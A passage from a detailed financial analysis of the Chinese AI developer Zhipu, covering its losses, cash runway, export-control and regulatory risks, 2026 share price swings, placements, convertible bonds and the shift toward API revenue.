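|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57.4 | 124.5 | 312.4 | 724.3 |
| Research and development | 84.4 | 528.9 | 2,195.4 | 3,180.4 |
| Computing fees within research | 14.6 | 311.7 | 1,552.8 | 1,145.1 in the first half |
| Net loss | 143.7 | 788.0 | 2,958.0 | 4,718.2 |
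| Adjusted loss | 97.4 | 621.0 | 2,465.6 | 3,182.0 |

Revenue more than doubled every year, but research spending grew faster until 2025. In 2022 Zhipu spent 1.5 yuan on research for each yuan of revenue. The figure rose to 7.0 yuan in 2024 and fell to 4.4 in 2025.

Computing accounts for most of the increase in research spending. Its share rose from 17% in 2022 to 71% in 2024, when Zhipu spent about five yuan on research computing for every yuan of revenue. Computing to serve customers cost only 30 million yuan that year, about 2% of what Zhipu spent on computing for research.

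Zhipu also spent 387.5 million yuan on sales and marketing in 2024, more than its revenue that year. In 2025 this spending hardly changed while revenue more than doubled, which is one of the better signs in the accounts.

#### Two different losses for 2025

Zhipu reported a net loss of 4,718 million yuan and an adjusted loss of 3,182 million yuan, which excludes three items.

| | Million yuan |
|---|---|
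| Net loss for 2025 | 4,718.2 |
| Less: growth in the obligation to buy back investors' shares | 937.4 |
| Less: pay in the form of shares | 558.3 |
| Less: cost of preparing the listing | 40.6 |
| Adjusted loss | 3,182.0 |

The largest item comes from investors' right to have their shares bought back. As long as they could regain that right, Zhipu had to record the shares as a debt. The debt grew each year, and the growth counted as a loss although no money left the company. When Zhipu listed, the debt became ordinary share capital, so it is reasonable to leave this item out when judging the business.

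The debt also explains why Zhipu's liabilities exceeded its assets by 8.11 billion yuan at the end of 2025. Without the 10.07 billion it owed investors on paper, its assets would have exceeded its liabilities by almost 2 billion, before it received any money from the listing.

Share-based pay is harder to dismiss. Zhipu spends no cash when it gives employees shares, but the other shareholders then own less of the company, and without the shares Zhipu would probably have to offer higher salaries. This cost rose from 23.6 million yuan in 2024 to 558.3 million in 2025. The adjusted loss grew by 29% that year. If share-based pay is included, the growth is 50%:

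(3,182.0 + 558.3) ÷ (2,465.6 + 23.6) ≈ 1.50

The second figure is a better guide to how quickly the cost of running Zhipu was rising.

### How long the money would last

Zhipu calculated in the prospectus that it used 327 million yuan in cash a month in the first half of 2025. At the end of October it had 8.94 billion yuan available, including unused bank credit.

8,943 ÷ 327.3 ≈ 27 months

The net proceeds of the basic offering raised the estimate to 39 months, but this was optimistic. Much of the 8.94 billion was credit, which Zhipu would have to repay, and its cash in the bank at the end of December would last only about seven months at the same rate of spending. The estimate also assumed that monthly spending would stay the same, but research spending in the first half of 2026 was a third higher than a year earlier.

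Zhipu expected HK$4.17 billion from the basic offering after costs, and etnet gives the same plan for it as the prospectus:

| Purpose | Share | HK$ million |
|---|---|---|
| Research on general-purpose models | 70% | 2,921 |
| Improving the platform through which customers use the models | 10% | 417 |
| Business partners and strategic investments | 10% | 417 |
| Working capital | 10% | 417 |

The research portion of the net proceeds was worth about 2.65 billion yuan, enough for ten months of research at the 2025 rate of spending, so Zhipu would soon need either much higher revenue or more investors. If it continued to spend about 72% of its research budget on computing, as it did in the first half of 2025, about half of the total net proceeds would go to suppliers of computing power.

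### What Zhipu told investors about export controls

The prospectus has a long section on risks, which companies include partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Many of the warnings would apply to any technology company, but those on export controls are more specific.

Zhipu told investors it had taken measures to comply with the Entity List restrictions but couldn't promise that its staff would always follow them. It also warned that the United States might restrict rented computing, either by changing its export rules or through the bill on remote access then before Congress. The United States changed its export rules to restrict rented computing on 19 November 2026, less than eleven months after Zhipu published the prospectus.

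The directors nevertheless said that the designation had not materially harmed the business and would not do so in the near future. They reasoned that Zhipu had not relied on items covered by US export rules between 2022 and mid-2025, and they assumed that the restrictions would not expand. The restrictions later expanded, so investors could no longer rely on that assurance by the end of 2026.

The first ground is hard to reconcile with Zhipu's history. In 2022 the company provided the cluster of Nvidia chips that trained GLM-130B, and such chips generally fall under US export rules. The directors' statement makes sense if they meant only goods, software and technology that Zhipu had acquired itself, not chips that belonged to a supplier. That reading would fit the law at the time, but it leaves out dependence on suppliers' chips, which matters most for a company that rents most of its computing.

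In the prospectus's risk section, Zhipu described the Entity List restrictions but left out the US government's reason for imposing them, its accusation that Zhipu advances China's military modernization. The reason matters to investors because it affects how likely Zhipu is to get off the list or face further sanctions.

### Dependence on computing suppliers

Zhipu acknowledged that it was "highly dependent" on other companies for computing. It warned that prices could rise, that suppliers could run short or withdraw their services, and that it might not find replacements in time. US export controls could also affect it by limiting what its suppliers could buy.

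No single supplier seems to have been indispensable. The largest accounted for 33% of Zhipu's purchases in 2022 but only 13% in the first half of 2025, when the five largest together accounted for half. These figures include hardware, data and marketing as well as computing. Zhipu also said in the prospectus that it expected no serious technical difficulty in changing computing providers. This is consistent with the warning, because being able to switch providers helps little when none of them has enough spare capacity. Such a shortage began in February 2026, a month after the listing.

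The risk section doesn't break this computing down by type of chip or by country. Investors needed both to judge the risk from a US ban on renting American chips abroad. Such a ban could delay the next model if many of the rented machines were Nvidia machines in Malaysia or Singapore, but would hardly have mattered if most used Chinese chips in China.

### The Chinese state in the risk section

Zhipu's warnings about Chinese AI regulation mostly concern compliance. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public is responsible for the content its models produce, must protect personal information and must use lawful training data. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms. Zhipu warned that regulators might interpret the rules differently or add new ones, and that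 it could face penalties even if it believed it had complied.

Another risk was that China could classify Zhipu's platform as "critical information infrastructure", a category that includes important networks in energy, finance and government. Zhipu had received no notice of such a classification by late December 2025. If classified, it would need a state security review before buying equipment or services that might affect national security. This could make it harder to use foreign technology even where the United States allowed the sale.

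Zhipu said much less about how political content rules might make its models less useful to the foreign customers it wanted to attract.

Zhipu also warned that local governments could reduce or cancel their grants. Deferred income, where Zhipu records grants it has not yet used, rose from 34.8 million yuan at the end of 2024 to 180.1 million a year later, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology. If the new amount also consists of grants, this support was growing quickly but still equalled less than 6% of a year's research spending.

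More importantly, the risk section does not warn that government shareholders' interest in local jobs and computing centres might conflict with other investors' interest in profit, though Zhipu disclosed those shareholders in detail elsewhere in the prospectus. Foreign customers or governments might also distrust a company in which Chinese public bodies held more than a fifth of the shares.

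## New capital and a change of business after the listing, 2026

Zhipu raised about US$9.6 billion by selling shares and bonds between January and September 2026, roughly sixteen times what state-linked investors had put in before the listing. Its share price rose to more than 25 times the offer price in June, then lost most of that gain.

### The share price

The market values below count all of Zhipu's shares, including the unlisted ones, at the price of the H shares.

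| Date in 2026 | Price (HK$) | Market value (HK$ billion) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | 116.20 (offer) | 51 | Listing |
| Early June | 1,291 (high to that point) | 576 | Shanghai plan announced |
| 22 June | About 2,240 | 1,000 | GLM-5.2 rises to second place on a coding ranking |
| 26 June | 2,980 | 1,329 | Record high |
| 8 July | 1,825 | 814 | Cornerstone investors free to sell |
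| 1 September | 1,230 | 573 | Half-year results, published the day before |
| 11 September | 793 | 369 | Last close before the US$5 billion financing |
| 17 September | 740 | 361 | Higher sales target |
| 8 December | 395.20 | 193 | Up 15% that morning |

Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) gives a slightly higher value at the offer price, HK$51.8 billion. That figure matches the offer price multiplied by the number of shares after the underwriters used their option to buy more.

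More than half of the climb came in June. On 15 June the price rose by as much as 48% during the day, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, linked the jump to the open-source release of GLM-5.2 and to rising prices for the best American models. Zhipu's subscription cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans. A week later the company's market value passed HK$1 trillion (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*).

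Li (2026) asked in *Z.ai's HK$1tn rally tests China AI boom* whether investors were pricing a real advance in technology or "a thin-float capital-market fever". Until July, while cornerstone and earlier investors couldn't sell, Zhipu's float (the shares available to trade) was only about 3.9% of the company, including the extra shares from the underwriters' option.

At the record price, trading in shares worth about HK$52 billion set the value of the whole company at HK$1.33 trillion. GLM-5.2 was a good reason for the price to rise, but the small float probably explains much of the increase.

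Zhipu's share price was already falling when the cornerstone investors' lock-up ended on 8 July. The Business Times' *Zhipu said to weigh multibillion-dollar share sale in Hong Kong* (2026) had pointed out that date two weeks earlier. The closing price averaged HK$1,702 over the five trading days to 8 July, 43% below the record. Other investors may have sold early because they expected the cornerstone investors to take their profits.

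The shares fell steeply again between 1 and 11 September, losing more than a third of their value. The US distillation advisory, issued on 8 September, may have contributed. Investors may also have expected Zhipu to issue more shares. In July it had promised not to do so for 60 days after that month's sale closed, and it launched the next sale on 11 September, the last day of that period.

The reasons for the decline since September are less clear. On 15 October both Zhipu and MiniMax fell by more than 10%, which suggests that investors were worried about the whole industry. The US rule on rented chips in November may also have hurt the share price. Daily movements remained large. On 4 December Zhipu was up 20% in the morning but closed up only a little over 2%, according to 东方财富网's *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌* (2026).

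The last price in the table, from 第一财经's *港股AI概念股走高 智谱大涨15%* (2026), is 87% below the record but more than three times the offer price.

### What Zhipu raised

| Financing | Status | New shares | Price (HK$) | Amount before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong listing, with the underwriters' option | Completed in January and February | 43.03 million | 116.20 | HK$5.00 billion |
| July placement | Completed 13 July | 19.78 million | 1,588 | HK$31.41 billion |
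| September placement | Completed 16 September | 21.97 million | 714 | HK$15.68 billion |
| Convertible bonds | Issued in September | Up to 26.37 million, if converted | 892.50 | 20.14 billion yuan |
| Shanghai listing | Planned | Up to 38.8 million | Not set | Up to 15 billion yuan |

A placement is a quick sale of new shares to selected investors, usually at a discount. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) confirms that the July placement went through and raised HK$31.37 billion after costs. The company's monthly return, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月*, lists 21,965,000 more H shares than Zhipu had after the July sale and the full 20.14 billion yuan of bonds as outstanding, so both parts of the September financing were also completed.

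The July placement was the largest share sale by any company listed under Chapter 18C, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised the bank handling it. The Standard (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that investors had asked for more shares than were on offer, and that the top 20 received about 80% of the shares. But Zhipu sold at the bottom of the price range, which Reuters (2026) gave as HK$1,588 to HK$1,698.

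Zhipu's shares rose after it announced the first placement in July, according to *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026). They fell 9.1% on 14 September because the second placement would reduce existing shareholders' stakes, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion* (2026).

#### How quickly the money went

*Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return* (Lee, 2026) reported that Zhipu still had HK$2.84 billion of its listing proceeds on 29 May and concluded that it had no urgent need for more money. By 30 June it had only HK$308 million left, having spent more in that month than in the previous five.

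By mid-September, Zhipu had spent nearly 35% of the money it raised in July, or about HK$11 billion in two months. That is more than four times its research spending in the first half of the year. Some of it may have been for computing that Zhipu will use over a longer period, since the company planned to use part of the proceeds to repay loans it had taken out to reserve computing power. At this rate, the rest of the July money and the September financing would last about eleven months.

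#### What happened to the state's share

The new sales reduced every earlier shareholder's percentage. The founders' group held 27.3% of Zhipu at the end of November, down from 30.2% after the January offering. The state-linked investors from before the listing held about 17.5%, or nearly 20% if Huakong kept its founding shares. Those investors can't sell until January 2027, so these figures should be fairly accurate, but they exclude any shares the same governments bought later.

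The new sales may also have brought in state money. The Standard lists sovereign wealth funds, which invest for national governments, among the July buyers but does not name them or their countries. State-controlled CICC handled the sale through its Hong Kong arm.

### How the convertible bonds work

A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. Zhipu's bonds pay no interest and fall due on 16 September 2027. Wu (2026) reported in *China’s Z.AI raises $5 billion from new share, convertible bond sales* that investors paid 100.5% of face value.

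At maturity that buyer gets 1 million yuan back, paid in US dollars, and has lost 5,000 yuan. The attraction is the right to take shares instead. The conversion price is HK$892.50, and at the exchange rate implied by the monthly return, 1 million yuan is about HK$1,168,000:

1,168,000 ÷ 892.50 ≈ 1,309 shares

| Share price | Value of 1,309 shares | Better choice at maturity |
|---|---|---|
| HK$395.20 | About 443,000 yuan | Repayment |
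| HK$892.50 | About 1,000,000 yuan | No difference |
| HK$1,200 | About 1,344,000 yuan | Shares |

Dina (2026), in *Z.ai raises $5bn in Hong Kong including $3bn of zero-interest bonds*, says the bond's buyers mainly wanted a chance to profit from the shares. They also have some protection if the shares fall. An investor who bought shares in the September placement at HK$714 had lost 45% by 8 December, while a bondholder can still expect almost all of the money back if Zhipu is able to pay.

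From 18 February 2027, Zhipu may repay all the bonds early if its share price has been at least 30% above the conversion price, or about HK$1,160, on 20 out of 30 trading days. Holders would then normally convert their bonds into shares, which would be worth more than the repayment, so Zhipu wouldn't have to repay them in cash.

Zhipu's shares would have to more than double from their December price before it made sense for bondholders to convert. If they don't convert, Zhipu must repay 20.14 billion yuan in September 2027, 21 times its revenue in the first half of 2026.

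### How American institutions could buy

Zhipu kept Americans out of the January offering. In February, Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Full Exercise of the Over-Allotment Option* (2026) still cited the outbound investment rule's definition of a US person and described sales outside the United States. But in July, Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) allowed sales in the United States to "qualified institutional buyers", generally institutions with at least $100 million invested in securities.

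Suppose a Californian pension fund wanted to buy 10,000 of the new shares for HK$15.88 million. American securities law normally requires a company to register shares before selling them in the United States, but Rule 144A lets large institutions buy unregistered ones. The outbound investment rule has an exception for new shares that match those already trading, and according to Zhipu's filing, the July shares have the same rights as its existing ones. The fund wouldn't need a licence to buy the shares, because the Entity List covers only exports to Zhipu.

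Zhipu used Linklaters as both its US and Hong Kong counsel for the sale (Linklaters, 2026). The company didn't name the buyers, so it isn't known whether any were American institutions.

It is also unclear whether anyone in Congress or the administration objected to the sale. US agencies accused Zhipu of distillation five days before it announced the result of its September financing. The accusation concerned its models, not its fundraising, and the company still found buyers for US$5 billion of shares and bonds.

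The US designation was one reason Zhipu's HK$5 billion offering in January was closed to Americans, but it did not bar them from an offering six times as large six months later. The Entity List designation may still have deterred some investors or led them to demand a lower price, though that effect would be hard to separate from the ordinary discount on a large share sale.

### The Shanghai plan

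In June Zhipu proposed a second listing on Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board, or STAR Market, a market for technology companies. It would issue A shares, which trade in mainland China. Stockopedia's *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board* puts the offering at 2% to 8% of the company. Lee reports that it would raise up to 15 billion yuan, including 12 billion to develop general-purpose models.

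The plan needs approval from shareholders, the securities regulator and the Shanghai exchange. It was still a proposal in mid-September, and Zhipu had issued no A shares by the end of November. It is unclear whether the company has formally applied.

The fall in the share price has made the plan less attractive. The maximum of 38.8 million shares was worth about HK$50 billion at the early June high of HK$1,291, far more than Zhipu wanted to raise. They are worth about 13 billion yuan at HK$395.20, which is below the target and wouldn't cover the bonds. But Shanghai investors might pay more than those in Hong Kong, as Lee notes they have often done for Chinese technology companies.

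### From installations to API sales

Zhipu's latest accounts cover the first half of 2026, and its full-year results are due by the end of March 2027. The figures below, in millions of yuan, come from the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| API platform | 29.1 | 825.2 |
| Installed general-purpose models | 147.6 | 67.0 |
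| Installed enterprise agents | 13.7 | 55.6 |
| Technical services and others | 0.5 | 6.1 |
| Total revenue | 190.9 | 953.9 |
| Gross profit | 95.4 | 251.6 |
| Net loss | 2,357.9 | 2,072.0 |
| Adjusted loss | 1,752.0 | 1,964.1 |

On-premises work, which covers the last three kinds of revenue, fell from 84.8% to 13.5% of total revenue in a year, while the API platform's share rose to 86.5%.

API revenue rose more than 27-fold. Yicai Global reported that by the end of August, customers were using over 40 times as many tokens as at the end of 2025, and the average API price had more than doubled. Zhipu temporarily stopped selling its Coding Plan during the computing shortage that began in February.

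The API's gross margin, which doesn't count research costs, also rose from −0.4% to about 25%, partly because the cost of producing a token fell by 80% from the beginning of the year. API sales brought in about 206 million yuan of gross profit, roughly four fifths of the total. In 2025, installations had earned 88% of gross profit.

The net loss shrank at least partly because the obligation to buy back investors' shares no longer inflates it, but the adjusted loss grew by 12%.

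#### Does Zhipu still depend on public-sector customers?

Zhipu's dependence on public-sector customers has almost certainly fallen. In the first half of 2025, public-sector installations brought in perhaps 70 million yuan, or 36% of revenue. In the first half of 2026, installations for all customers made up only 13.5% of revenue. If public bodies and telecoms companies still bought 43% of those installations, their purchases brought in about 55 million yuan, or 6% of revenue.

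The change is mostly due to growth in other revenue. On-premises revenue fell by only a fifth, so Zhipu may have kept many of its public customers. Government offices and state enterprises can also use the API, and the published revenue table doesn't separate them from private companies. But public bodies would have to account for more than a quarter of API sales for their share of total revenue to match its early 2025 level.

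Zhipu's public-sector sales could grow again through CoWork, a new business in which agents carry out complex tasks within a customer's organisation. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* (2026) reports orders of more than 1 billion yuan since August, mainly for cybersecurity. That is more than Zhipu's first-half revenue. Zhipu hasn't said who placed the orders, though governments and state-owned banks are obvious customers for such a service.

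### What buyers of the shares are betting on

The argument for buying the shares depends on sales continuing to grow very quickly. In September Zhipu raised its target for annual recurring revenue at the end of 2026 from US$2.4 billion to US$3 billion. This measure estimates a year's income from current subscriptions and similar contracts. It differs from 2026 revenue, much of which the company earned before it had these customers.

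The target of US$3 billion a year is about US$250 million a month, compared with a monthly average of US$24 million in the first half. Zhipu's managers said computing power was no longer a major short-term constraint on growth. They also expected the company to start receiving a share of cloud companies' sales of GLM models in October. On 8 December the company was worth about US$25 billion, or eight times the target, down from 56 times at its peak in June.

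The main argument against the shares is that Zhipu needs far more money than it earns. In the first half, it spent 8.5 yuan on research for every yuan of gross profit. Dina reports that in June analysts expected it to stay deeply unprofitable and keep raising money for about three years. The lower share price makes raising money harder. In September, Zhipu issued 22 million shares to raise US$2 billion. At HK$395.20 a share, it would have to issue about 40 million to raise the same amount.

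About 178 million more H shares from before the listing will become tradable on 8 January 2027, when a one-year restriction ends. That is more than twice the number that could trade in November. Many belong to venture funds and city governments that paid far less than the current price. If they sell even a modest part of their holdings, the price could fall further.

The sales target is encouraging, but it is the company's own, and the half-year accounts are too old to test it. The bonds are a more certain problem because their amount and repayment date are fixed. Zhipu can repay them if it reserves enough of the money it has raised, but that would leave less for training models. If it spends that money and private investors won't lend more, city funds and state banks would be the most likely alternative, and Zhipu could depend on state money again.
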